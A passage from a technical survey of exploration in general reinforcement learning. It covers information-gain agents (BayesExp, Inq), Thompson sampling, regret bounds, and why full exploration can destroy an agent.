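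The bursts affect only a small share of steps on average. With natural logarithms, the expected number of exploratory steps up to step n is about (ln n)²/2, which is 95 for a million steps. The agent's value is also low just before a burst, because the burst is within the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this affects about 29 steps before each of roughly 14 bursts. Including the exploratory steps, about 500 steps in a million are bad. This share tends to 0, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1.

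It is also extremely slow. In the button example, the agent sees the higher reward only after pressing down eleven times in a row by chance. Because bursts are so rare, this typically takes something like 10⁴⁰ steps.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to effective horizons that grow more slowly than log t. They also believed AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if it explored in a similar way. A Bayesian agent can do better than exploring at random because it can work out in advance which actions would be most informative.

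### Information gain

Suppose the agent's history grows from h to hh′. The information gain measures how much its beliefs have changed:

IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′) · log( w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h) ).

The information gain IG is the relative entropy between the new posterior and the old one. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the weights stay the same. The agent can calculate how far it expects its beliefs to move, even though it cannot predict the direction. The expected information gain of a policy over m steps is the average of IG over the histories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability under the mixture ξ.

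For example, suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and otherwise gives 0. Both environments have a prior weight of 0.5. If the first pull pays, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the gain is

0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A failure gives the same gain with the weights reversed, so the expected gain of the first pull is also 0.28 bits. The expected gain of the second pull is 0.18 bits. If the second result contradicts the first, the weights return to 0.5 and 0.5, and the gain is 0.32 bits even though the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start. Leike instead defines the gain as the fall in the entropy of the posterior, which here is −0.28 bits. The expected gain is the same under both definitions.

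If a second arm pays with probability 0.5 in both environments, its expected information gain is always 0, but each result has a full bit of entropy. After one pull of the first arm, that arm's next result has only 0.90 bits, so an agent that looked for unpredictable outcomes would prefer the second arm and could pull it forever without learning anything. Laurent Orseau introduced these entropy-seeking agents in 2011. Leike reports this weakness, and Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed information-seeking agents in 2013 to avoid it.

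An agent can gain only a limited amount of information in its life. Over successive periods, the logarithms in the definition add up to log(w(ν | h) / w(ν)) for each environment ν, where h is now the whole history. No posterior weight exceeds 1, so the expected total under the mixture is at most

Ent(w) = Σ w(ν) · log(1/w(ν)),

the entropy of the prior. In the example this is 1 bit, however often the agent pulls the arm. To turn this into a statement about the true environment, add up the expected gains at the start of each period. This sum is never negative, and μ contributes a share w(μ) to its average under ξ, so its expected value in μ is at most Ent(w)/w(μ).

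Once even the most informative policy has a low expected gain, the agent can evaluate every policy accurately. The expected gain of a policy equals Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν, ξ), where KL(ν, ξ) is the relative entropy between the forecasts of ν and ξ under that policy. All the terms are non-negative, so

KL(μ, ξ) ≤ expected gain / w(μ | h).

If μ has a posterior weight of 0.5 and the expected information gain is 0.01 nats, then KL(μ, ξ) is at most 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability ξ gives to any event over those m steps, and the value it gives to the policy, differ from those under μ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. This bound holds for every policy the agent could have followed, whereas merging gives such accuracy only for the policy it does follow.

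### BayesExp

Lattimore's thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013) combines a Bayesian agent that seeks reward with one that seeks information, in an agent called BayesExp. The designer chooses thresholds ε₁ ≥ ε₂ ≥ … that tend to 0. At step t, unless it is already exploring, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over one effective horizon of Hₜ(εₜ) steps. If this gain exceeds εₜ, the agent follows that policy for all Hₜ(εₜ) steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

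In the earlier example, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B has a prior probability of 0.05 of always giving 1, and otherwise always gives 0. For γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B. The expected information gain from pulling B is the entropy of the prior, about 0.2 nats. With the threshold εₜ = t^(−1/4), BayesExp starts exploring around step 644, when the threshold falls below this value, and learns from a single pull which reward B gives.

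The threshold has to keep falling because in larger classes the agent may always have more to learn. In the class where arm B might start giving reward at any step, an agent with a fixed threshold would eventually consider a late start too improbable to check. BayesExp checks infinitely often, but more and more rarely.

The entropy bound limits how often BayesExp explores. Every exploration phase up to step t has an expected gain above εₜ, and the expected gains of all phases together have a finite sum with probability 1. The number of phases up to step t is therefore at most C/εₜ for some finite C. Each phase lasts at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps if the horizon does not shrink, so the share of time spent exploring tends to 0 if

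Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t.

The rest of the time, the agent evaluates all policies more and more accurately, and the Bayes-optimal policy is close to the true optimum. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class whose prior has finite entropy.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that presents browser-based implementations of these agents, states the result without the condition on the horizon. This argument depends on that condition. For γ = 0.9 and εₜ = t^(−1/4), Hₜ(εₜ) is 33 at step one million. If B is the good arm in the two-arm example, the expected number of exploration phases by then is at most about 125, or about 4,100 steps. With εₜ = 1/t, the bound on the exploration time grows faster than t, so it is useless. Under the discount γₖ = 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to t, so no choice of thresholds satisfies the condition. This agrees with the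 2011 impossibility theorem for far-sighted agents.

### BayesExp with a finite error bound

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) used the name BayesExp for a related agent with a finite class of K environments and equal prior weights. This agent explores when forecasts differ and does not calculate information gain. It considers only the optimal policies for the remaining environments and for the mixture. For each policy, it compares each remaining environment's forecast with the mixture's over the next d steps, about one effective horizon. The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If the greatest distance exceeds ε(1 − γ)/4, the agent follows the policy that gave that distance for d steps. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

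For each environment, the agent keeps a running total of the squared distances between that environment's forecasts and the mixture's. It deletes the environment when this score exceeds ln(4K/δ²), where K is the number of environments. The outcomes affect the scores only through the posterior. The mixture soon agrees with the true environment μ, so μ's score stops growing. The probability that μ's score ever exceeds the limit is at most δ/2. For 10 environments and δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.7, however long the agent lives.

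In this version, the prior weight 1/K plays the role that the prior's entropy plays in Lattimore's original. Each exploration phase adds at least (ε(1 − γ)/4)² to the score of some remaining environment. Since no score can go far above the limit, the number of phases is at most

16K/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(4K/δ²).

As with MERL, the bound must also cover steps at which exploration is likely to begin soon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unnormalised value falls short of the optimum by more than ε on at most

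416Kd/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(4K/δ²)

steps. For 10 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 27 billion, whereas MERL's constants give several times 10¹⁵. Unlike MERL, BayesExp updates every environment's score in each exploration phase and uses the observations as well as the rewards.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved a lower bound that matches this bound up to a factor of ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))). In the simplest form of their construction, a safe arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky arm gives a reward of 1 slightly more than half of the time. In environment k, the risky arm becomes slightly worse than the safe one after the kth of K long phases. At the start of every phase, the agent has to find out whether this change has just happened, which it can do only by trying the risky arm. To be right in all K phases, it must test more thoroughly in each one, which adds a factor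 of ln K that is not needed when the arms never change.

BayesExp learns much faster in easy environments than in the worst case. Suppose γ = 0 and there are 10 arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.5 − Δ. With δ = 0.05, BayesExp makes at most about 3,300 errors for Δ = 0.3 and about 3 million for Δ = 0.01.

### Inq: exploration with a vanishing probability

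Neither version of BayesExp is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. The agent commits to each exploration phase, so its value drops at the start of every phase, and the original version keeps starting new ones. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem with the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), which decides at random at every step whether to explore.

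An m-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m. It also considers those that would have started k steps earlier, for each k below m, because otherwise it could take the first step of an expedition but never the second. It takes the next action of the m-step expedition that started k steps ago with probability

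ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G },

where G is the expected information gain of the expedition at its start and η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first term in the minimum ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1, since the m possible starting times for each length contribute at most 1/(m(m + 1)), and the sum of these numbers over all m is 1.

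In the example with one arm and two hypotheses, the first pull has an expected gain of 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats. With η = 1, Inq therefore chooses the one-step expedition with probability 0.19 at first and 0.13 after one pull. Long expeditions are much less likely. Inq completes a particular ten-step expedition with probability at most (1/1,100)¹⁰, about 4 × 10⁻³¹, although steps from different expeditions can also combine into the same sequence of actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would drop repeatedly.

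The theorem for Inq covers all computable environments, including stochastic ones. If the effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is bounded for every ε, as it is under geometric discounting, the gap between Inq's value and the optimum tends to 0 with probability 1. The prior must have finite entropy, so each environment ν is given a weight proportional to 2^(−(1 + c)K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν and c is any positive constant.

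The proof uses the entropy bound again. Suppose an m-step expedition has probability ρ. Inq completes it with probability at least ρᵐ, and its expected gain is at least ρ/η, so the expected information from completing it is at least ρᵐ⁺¹/η. Expeditions that start at neighbouring steps overlap, so one has to count the available information up to m times. In the true environment, the sum over all steps therefore satisfies

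E[Σ ρᵐ⁺¹] ≤ m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ).

A sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms tend to 0, so ρ tends to 0 for every m. Three things follow:

- The total probability of exploring tends to 0. The caps make the contribution of all long expeditions small, and only finitely many short ones remain.
- The expected gain of even the best m-step expedition tends to 0. By the inequality for KL(μ, ξ), the mixture then predicts the next m steps accurately under every policy. This step uses the fact that the posterior weight of μ stays above some positive number.
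- Because the horizon is bounded, a fixed m is enough to determine every value up to ε. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore nearly optimal in μ, and Inq follows it for the next m steps with a probability that tends to 1.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem rules out strong optimality only for deterministic policies, and its proof relies on a time step after which the policy makes no more long exploratory runs. Inq need not have such a step. It keeps a positive probability of making any exploratory run that could still reveal something, so it eventually finds any hidden reward. These runs hardly reduce Inq's value because they are unlikely, and the value is an average over the agent's own random choices that weights each run by its probability.

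Randomness alone is not enough, because single exploratory steps taken with probability 1/t would eventually stop forming long runs. Inq's exploration probability falls only as less information remains to be gained, not on a fixed schedule.

The proof fails if the horizon grows without limit, because Inq learns to predict any fixed number of steps ahead, but perhaps not a number that keeps increasing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that Inq is computable for finite classes of environments but not for the class of all computable environments, for which no strongly optimal policy is computable.

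### Tests in grid-worlds

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Inq on square grids in which one cell contains a reward dispenser. Each time the agent enters that cell, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. The discount factor was 0.99, η was 1, and each result was an average over 50 simulations. The agents planned six steps ahead using Monte Carlo tree search with 600 samples, which estimates values from simulated futures.

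On a 10 × 10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues say this is likely because the Thompson sampling agent often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away, and then moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells nearby.

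Catt (2022) writes in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Inq can outperform other known asymptotically optimal agents. These results support that claim only for Thompson sampling on the larger grid. The experiments also provide little evidence about the theorem. With γ = 0.99, the first six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the discount weight, so the agents ignored most of the future that the theory requires them to consider. Exploring a grid well mostly means visiting new cells, which is much simpler than designing an experiment in a general environment.

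### Is it worth learning about bad options?

Information gain does not depend on reward. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.8, and arm C gives the same reward on every pull, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. There is no reason to pull C, since A is better in both cases. But one pull of C yields one bit of information, or 0.69 in natural units. Lattimore's original BayesExp pulls C as soon as the threshold is below that, and with η = 1, Inq's one-step expedition alone has a probability of 1/2 at the first step. Sunehag and Hutter call this kind of experiment irrational.

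The waste is limited because the agent learns each piece of information only once. In this example, the agent loses at least half a unit of reward on one pull and then has nothing left to learn. But in a large class of environments, it may have to answer many irrelevant questions before it finds something useful. The entropy bound limits the total exploration but does not ensure that the agent answers useful questions first.

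However, an agent in a general environment often can't tell in advance which questions are irrelevant. In the 100-door example, reading the sign provides 6.6 bits, while opening a door provides about 0.08 bits on average, so an information-seeking agent reads the sign first, unlike an optimist. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that information-theoretic strategies are among the few known methods for learning general environments.

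An agent can also avoid some of the waste. The 2014 version of BayesExp explores only with policies that are optimal for a remaining environment or for the mixture, so it never pulls arm C. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes replacing information gain with a measure that takes reward into account. The measure is roughly how uncertain the values of the possible optimal policies still are, averaged over the agent's beliefs. In the example with arm C, the only optimal policy is to pull A, which is worth 0.8 in both environments, so the exploration potential is 0 although a full bit of information is still available. The paper shows that driving this quantity to 0 is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality. A low information gain is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent can act optimally without learning what reward arm C gives. If an untried arm may lead to either heaven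 or hell, though, its value is highly uncertain, and either measure gives the agent a reason to try it.

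## Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Unlike BayesExp and Inq, it explores without first calculating how much it can expect to learn. An environment with a posterior weight of 0.05 therefore determines the agent's behaviour after about one draw in twenty, even if a Bayes-optimal agent would consider it too improbable to act on.

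William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between the arms of a slot machine, and Malcolm Strens applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000. In 2016, Leike and colleagues extended it to general environments and showed that their version is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment, for any discount weights with a finite sum.

### One draw per horizon

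The designer chooses thresholds ε₁ ≥ ε₂ ≥ … that tend to 0. The agent then repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment ρ, where each environment's probability is its current posterior weight.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for Hₜ(εₜ) steps, where t is the step of the draw.

A Bayes-optimal agent averages the environments and looks for the policy that is best for the average. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that Thompson sampling instead averages over the optimal policies of the individual environments.

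In the two-arm example, arm A always gives reward 0.5, and arm B always gives either 1, with prior probability 0.05, or 0. Until the agent tries B, each draw has a 0.05 chance of selecting it, so the agent first tries B on the 20th draw on average. For γ = 0.9 and a fixed ε of 0.01, the agent follows each draw for a horizon of 44 steps, so it spends an average of 19 × 44 = 836 steps on arm A first. If B gives 1, the agent stays with it forever. If B gives 0, the first pull shows that the sampled environment is wrong, but the agent keeps pulling B until the 44 steps are over and loses 22 units of reward compared with pulling A.

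Keeping the same sampled environment for several steps seems wasteful, and an agent could instead draw a new one at every step. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested this in 2010, when they first proposed Thompson sampling for general environments. According to Leike and colleagues, Ortega and Braun proved that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes of environments and under two strong assumptions, about the posterior's behaviour and the environments' similarity.

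The 2016 theorem does not cover the version that resamples at every step, which has difficulty with long plans. In the button example, the agent has to press down eleven times in a row to see the higher reward. Suppose the environment with this reward has a weight of 0.01 and γ is 0.99. An agent that keeps its sample for a whole horizon needs 100 draws on average to get this environment. An agent that resamples at every step must draw it eleven times in a row, which has probability 10⁻²² for any given eleven steps.

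Leike nevertheless expects that resampling at every step can achieve strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions about the discount function. He gives no proof.

### Why the sample's policy becomes nearly optimal

Suppose the agent draws an environment ρ whose optimal policy does badly in the true environment μ. If ρ predicts more reward than the agent can get in μ, the actual rewards fall short and ρ loses weight. If ρ predicts less than the optimum in μ, following its policy may produce no evidence against ρ. For example, when B is the good arm, pulling A produces exactly what the false environment predicts. But the agent also sometimes draws μ, whose optimal policy then earns more reward than is possible in ρ, so ρ loses weight.

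Leike offers this as the intuition and notes that it is not hard to make precise for deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, low rewards may be due to bad luck, so the proof uses a different argument.

The proof first shows that the posterior converges. Under the mixture ξ, the expected weight of an environment after the next percept equals its present weight. Since the weight is also bounded, it converges with probability 1 under ξ, by the martingale convergence theorem. It also converges with probability 1 under the true environment μ, because every event has at least w(μ) times as much probability under ξ as under μ. With high probability, from some step on, a finite set of environments, including the true one, holds nearly all the weight, and each keeps a weight of at least some w₀ > 0.

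These survivors must also make similar predictions about what the agent will see. By on-policy merging, the posterior-weighted average distance between their predictions and those of ξ tends to 0 in expectation. But this result covers only predictions under the agent's own policy π_T, and the proof needs similar predictions under the survivors' optimal policies.

Here the random draws help. One effective horizon extends over at most two draws, so π_T follows the optimal policy π_ν of a given survivor ν for the whole horizon with probability at least w₀². Suppose μ and ρ disagree by D about the outcome of π_ν, where D is the largest difference in the probability of any event within the horizon. Then they disagree by at least w₀² · D about the outcome of π_T. Disagreements under different policies cannot cancel out, because the policy has no influence on whether μ or ρ gives a sequence of percepts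 the higher probability. Hence

disagreement about π_ν ≤ (disagreement about π_T) / w₀².

If every survivor has a weight of at least w₀ = 0.1 and the forecasts for π_T differ by at most 0.0001, the forecasts for each survivor's optimal policy differ by at most 0.01. Resampling at every step would change the factor w₀² to w₀ to the power of the horizon, which is 10⁻⁴⁴ for 44 steps.

Now let ρ be the environment the agent has drawn, and suppose that μ and ρ agree to within η about the values of π_μ and π_ρ. From the current history,

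V(π_ρ, μ) ≥ V(π_ρ, ρ) − η ≥ V(π_μ, ρ) − η ≥ V(π_μ, μ) − 2η.

The middle step holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. The sampled policy is therefore within 2η of the optimum in the true environment. The probability that the agent draws such a ρ tends to 1, so the gap tends to 0 in probability. Since the gap is bounded, it also tends to 0 in mean.

The argument depends on realizability because μ needs a positive weight. With this weight, the convergence results that hold under ξ also hold under μ, and the agent keeps drawing μ and testing the policy that is optimal for μ. If the class contained only the environment in which arm B pays 0, no draw would lead the agent to B. The proof also divides by prior weights, so it does not cover classes with a continuous parameter, where a single environment usually has prior probability 0.

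Unlike the theorem for BayesExp, this one has no condition on the horizon. Under the discount γₖ = 1/k², a bad draw at step t can determine the agent's behaviour for a period many times longer than t. For optimality in mean, it is enough that such draws become improbable, but a single one can greatly worsen the time average. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 theorem does not establish this.

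### A mistake that recurs forever

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with a class of environments ν∞, ν₁, ν₂, … and geometric discounting. In ν∞, action β gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action α gives 0 and takes the agent to a second state. From there, β gives 0 and returns the agent directly to the first state, while α gives 0 and sends it back by a detour that adds another step without reward. Environment νₖ is the same except that, from step k onwards, taking α twice leads to a reward of 1 and is the best plan.

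Let ν∞ be the true environment. When the agent takes α twice, it rules out every νₖ in which the way would already have been open. The remaining environments match all observations so far, so each keeps at least its prior weight. Once step k has passed, each draw therefore selects νₖ with at least its prior probability until the agent rules it out. It follows that, with probability 1, the agent takes α twice infinitely often.

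After the first α, the history shows that the agent has drawn one of the νₖ, and it is certain to take α again. An agent that turned back would have a value of γ/2, whereas this agent's value is at most γ²/2. The gap is therefore at least

(γ − γ²)/2,

which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9, or a tenth of the 0.45 available in the side room. It reappears forever, so the gap does not converge to 0 with probability 1. The expected gap does, because the untested environments have less and less weight and the agent enters the side room ever more rarely.

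The agent fails in this way because it commits to its sample. Inq, which is strongly optimal, decides at every step whether to explore, so it would usually turn back after the first α.

### From small gaps to small regret

Because regret compares the agent with a policy that played well from the beginning, small gaps lead to small regret only if early mistakes do not matter in the long run. An environment μ is recoverable if

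sup over π of | E\*[V⋆(μ, h)] − E^π[V⋆(μ, h)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where h is the history before step t. E\* averages over the histories that the optimal policy produces, and E^π over those that π produces. So even if the agent has followed the worst possible policy up to step t, it loses almost nothing by switching to the optimal policy only then. In the heaven-and-hell example the difference is 1 at every later step, so neither environment is recoverable. Thompson sampling offers no protection there. If an untried arm leads to heaven with probability 0.05 and otherwise to hell, the agent pulls it on the 20th draw on average.

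Leike and colleagues prove that every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, provided the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight γₜ is positive. Otherwise the agent does not care what it does at the steps with weight 0.
- The weights never increase. If they oscillated, the agent could act badly whenever the weight was low.
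- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, the agent could repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life so far on exploration.

For the proof, let dₖ be the benchmark policy's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. Recoverability implies that the best value still available at a late step t is nearly the same whichever of the two policies was followed until then. Because the agent is optimal in mean, it nearly attains this value, and the benchmark cannot exceed it. So for every ε > 0 there is a step t₀ after which the discounted average of all future differences dₖ stays below ε.

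Regret, however, is an undiscounted sum. Since the weights never increase, one can write this sum as a combination of the discounted averages with non-negative coefficients, apart from a remainder at the end. This gives

regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · Hₘ(ε).

For ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and a horizon of 44, the regret after a million steps is at most 10,000 + 9,900 + 45, or about 2 per cent of the steps. Under γₖ = 1/k², the horizon for the same ε is about 99 million by then, so the bound is useless.

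Geometric discounting satisfies the three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step in one room and 0 in another, and needs one step to return from the second room to the first. With γ = 0.9, being in the wrong room loses a tenth of the available value. The loss is the same at step ten and at step one million, so this harmless environment is not recoverable. In general, because the horizon is constant, recovery would have to become faster over time. A slot machine is recoverable because earlier pulls don't affect what the arms pay.

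A slowly growing horizon solves the problem. Leike and colleagues recommend the discount γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, whose effective horizon is about

2√t · ln(1/ε) + (ln(1/ε))².

(The published formula omits the factor 2.) For ε = 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million. It grows without limit but shrinks relative to the number of steps taken. An agent that spends one step in the wrong room loses about 1/(2√t) of the value, or 0.5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.05 per cent at step one million. With any growing horizon, every weakly communicating finite-state environment is recoverable, even if the agent sees the state only partially. Weakly communicating roughly means that the agent can always get back to every state that matters in the long run.

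Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose that at the first step the agent chooses between a reward of 0.5 at every step and ten rewards of 1 followed by 0.2 forever. With γ = 0.9, the second option has a normalized value of about 0.72, so the optimal policy takes it. Its regret after m ≥ 10 steps is 0.3m − 8.

The converse of the theorem is false, since an agent that pulls a bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has low regret without being optimal in mean. Thompson sampling does not follow such a fixed schedule of mistakes, and *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı, 2020) proves a partial converse for it. If there are countably many actions and the regret averaged over the prior is sublinear, an estimate based on the agent's actions converges to the optimal action with probability 1.

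### What the exploration costs under the prior

The Bayes-optimal agent by definition maximizes expected value under the prior, so Thompson sampling can at best match it. The gap depends on the class of environments and the prior. In the two-arm example with a horizon of 44 steps, Thompson sampling has an expected value of about 0.48, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never leaves arm A.

If the class contains the mixture ξ itself, as some universal classes do, the designer can make the difference as small as they like by giving ξ a large enough prior weight, such as 0.99. This weight never changes, because ξ predicts exactly as well as the mixture of the whole class, which is again ξ. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99 per cent of its draws. Leike and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling can have nearly the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence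 measure. However, giving ξ so much weight slows learning. In the two-arm example, the environment in which B gives a reward of 1 would have a weight of only 0.0005, and the agent would first try B after about 88,000 steps instead of 840.

In other classes Thompson sampling does very badly by this standard. Leike and colleagues consider a slot machine with one safe arm that pays slightly less than 1 and n other arms, of which one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.95, n is 100 with every position of the best arm equally likely, and γ is 0.9. Trying an unknown arm is worth at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.90, even if every later reward were 1, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm forever. Thompson sampling never pulls the safe arm, because it is not optimal in any environment of the class. It tries the other arms in random order and spends a full horizon on each,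 so its value under the prior is only about 0.01.

Over a long enough time, Thompson sampling collects more total reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. It wastes 49.5 horizons on average, or about 2,200 steps, on the search, and then collects a reward of 1 at every step. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.05 at every step, so after about 44,000 steps it has lost more in total. A designer who cares about total reward over a million steps would therefore prefer Thompson sampling. But an agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards more than 44 steps away, so by its own discounted measure the search loses far more than it gains.

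Thompson sampling considers only optimal policies, which can help or hurt exploration. It never investigates an arm that pays 0.1 or 0.3 when another pays 0.8, whereas BayesExp may do so. But in the example with 100 doors and a sign that shows the good one, Thompson sampling never reads the sign, because in every environment it can draw, the best policy is to open the right door at once. Leike and colleagues report that Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári identified this as a fundamental flaw of both Thompson sampling and optimism. The most efficient way to explore may involve actions that the agent already knows are suboptimal, which neither method takes. The flaw went unnoticed for a long time because it does not arise in ordinary slot machines or in small Markov decision processes.

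### Rates in narrower classes

The 2016 theorem does not bound the time the agent needs, and the prior weights alone can cause long delays. If the kth environment has weight 2⁻ᵏ and nothing the agent sees changes the weights, the agent needs 2ᵏ draws on average to draw that environment once. For k = 30, this is about a billion.

Rates exist for classes with more structure. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied Markov decision processes with S states and A actions that start afresh every τ steps. The agent draws one model per episode, and its expected regret after T steps is at most of order

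τS√(AT),

up to logarithmic factors. This is regret averaged over the prior, so it may be much higher in an environment that the prior makes improbable. The 2016 theorem gives no rate, but it holds in every environment of the class.

The proof of such bounds is short because of what *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) calls the posterior sampling lemma. If the true model is drawn from the prior, then the sampled model and the true model have the same distribution given the data so far. The optimal value in the sampled model therefore equals, on average, the optimal value in the true model. An optimistic agent has to choose a favourable model to avoid underestimating the optimal value, while Thompson sampling estimates it correctly on average. The remaining regret is the difference between the value of the agent's policy in the sampled model and its value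 in the true model, and the agent collects data about that policy by following it.

Later work extends these bounds to larger classes of episodic problems. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of order H√(dT), where H is the length of an episode and d is a dimension of the space of environments. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves sublinear regret for unbounded state spaces, with a Gaussian process as the model of the dynamics.

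*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) comes closer to the general problem by dropping episodes. Its agent discounts rewards and draws a new parameter at every step. The expected gap to the optimum falls exponentially fast, and under mild further conditions the gap also converges to 0 with probability 1, so resampling at every step leads to strong optimality in this class. The result requires finitely many parameters, observations informative enough to tell them apart, and uniformly positive transition densities. The positivity condition rules out traps. The informativeness condition excludes cases like the two-arm example, in which the agent can pull arm A forever without learning anything about B.

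*Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent for partially observable environments that draws one model from its posterior in each episode and follows that model's optimal policy. With A actions and O possible observations, its regret after K episodes of H steps, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √((OA)ᴴK), up to polynomial and logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(Aᴴ⁻¹K), so exponential dependence on H is unavoidable in general. With 10 actions and 11 steps, the lower bound is of order 100,000√K, so the average loss per episode may not become small until after some ten billion episodes. If the observations are weakly revealing with parameter α, the upper bound becomes polynomial in all quantities and grows as √K/α². Thompson sampling only has to solve the model it has drawn, which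 is hard in the worst case but easier than searching all plausible models and policies together, as the optimistic algorithm OMLE must.

Tang and colleagues also describe a 2022 result by Mehdi Jafarnia Jahromi and others for partially observable environments without resets. Regret grows only as log T if there are finitely many possible parameters and some further assumptions hold. In general, it grows as T^(2/3), provided that the agent has an estimator of the transition probabilities that converges at a certain rate. Tang and colleagues object that finding such an estimator is often one of the main difficulties of the learning problem and that some of the other assumptions cannot be verified.

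## Why full exploration is dangerous, and an agent that lets a mentor explore

An agent that must do well in every computable environment must eventually try every action, because in one of those environments that action leads to permanently high reward. If the same action is fatal in the true environment, exploring will eventually destroy the agent. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a formal version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

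### The lever that the agent has to pull

Suppose a button gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. In the true environment μ, pulling the lever next to it destroys the agent, so all later rewards are 0. Could a strongly asymptotically optimal agent avoid ever pulling the lever?

A second environment ν is identical to μ until the agent pulls the lever, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. As long as the agent doesn't pull the lever, it sees the same things in both environments, so it acts the same way. If it never pulls the lever in μ, it never pulls it in ν either, and there it gets 1/2 at every step while 1 is available. This contradicts strong optimality in ν, which is a computable environment if μ is. The agent must therefore pull the lever with probability 1.

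Even if the first pull is harmless, the agent has to keep pulling the lever for as long as it can, because the class also contains environments in which the second pull, or the hundredth, leads to heaven. If each pull destroys the agent with probability 0.001, it survives 1,000 pulls with probability 0.37 and 10,000 pulls with probability 0.00005.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove this for action sequences of any length in their Try Everything Lemma. The lemma covers any computable deterministic policy, any number of steps m, and any situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program can recognise from the history. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent follows the policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

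This is surprising for an agent with a short horizon. With γ = 0.9, a heaven that takes ten unrewarded presses of a button to reach is worth less than a steady reward of 1/2, so an agent that knew about it would not seek it. But the proof adds one press at a time. By the argument about the lever, the agent must make the first press infinitely often. In an environment where two presses in a row lead to heaven, each first press leaves the agent one action away, and the second press is worth 1. The agent must therefore press twice in a row infinitely often, and the same reasoning applies to the third press, the fourth and so on. The lemma holds for any discount function because heaven is always just one action away. Cohen and colleagues' proof that the agent Inq is strongly optimal does require a bounded horizon.

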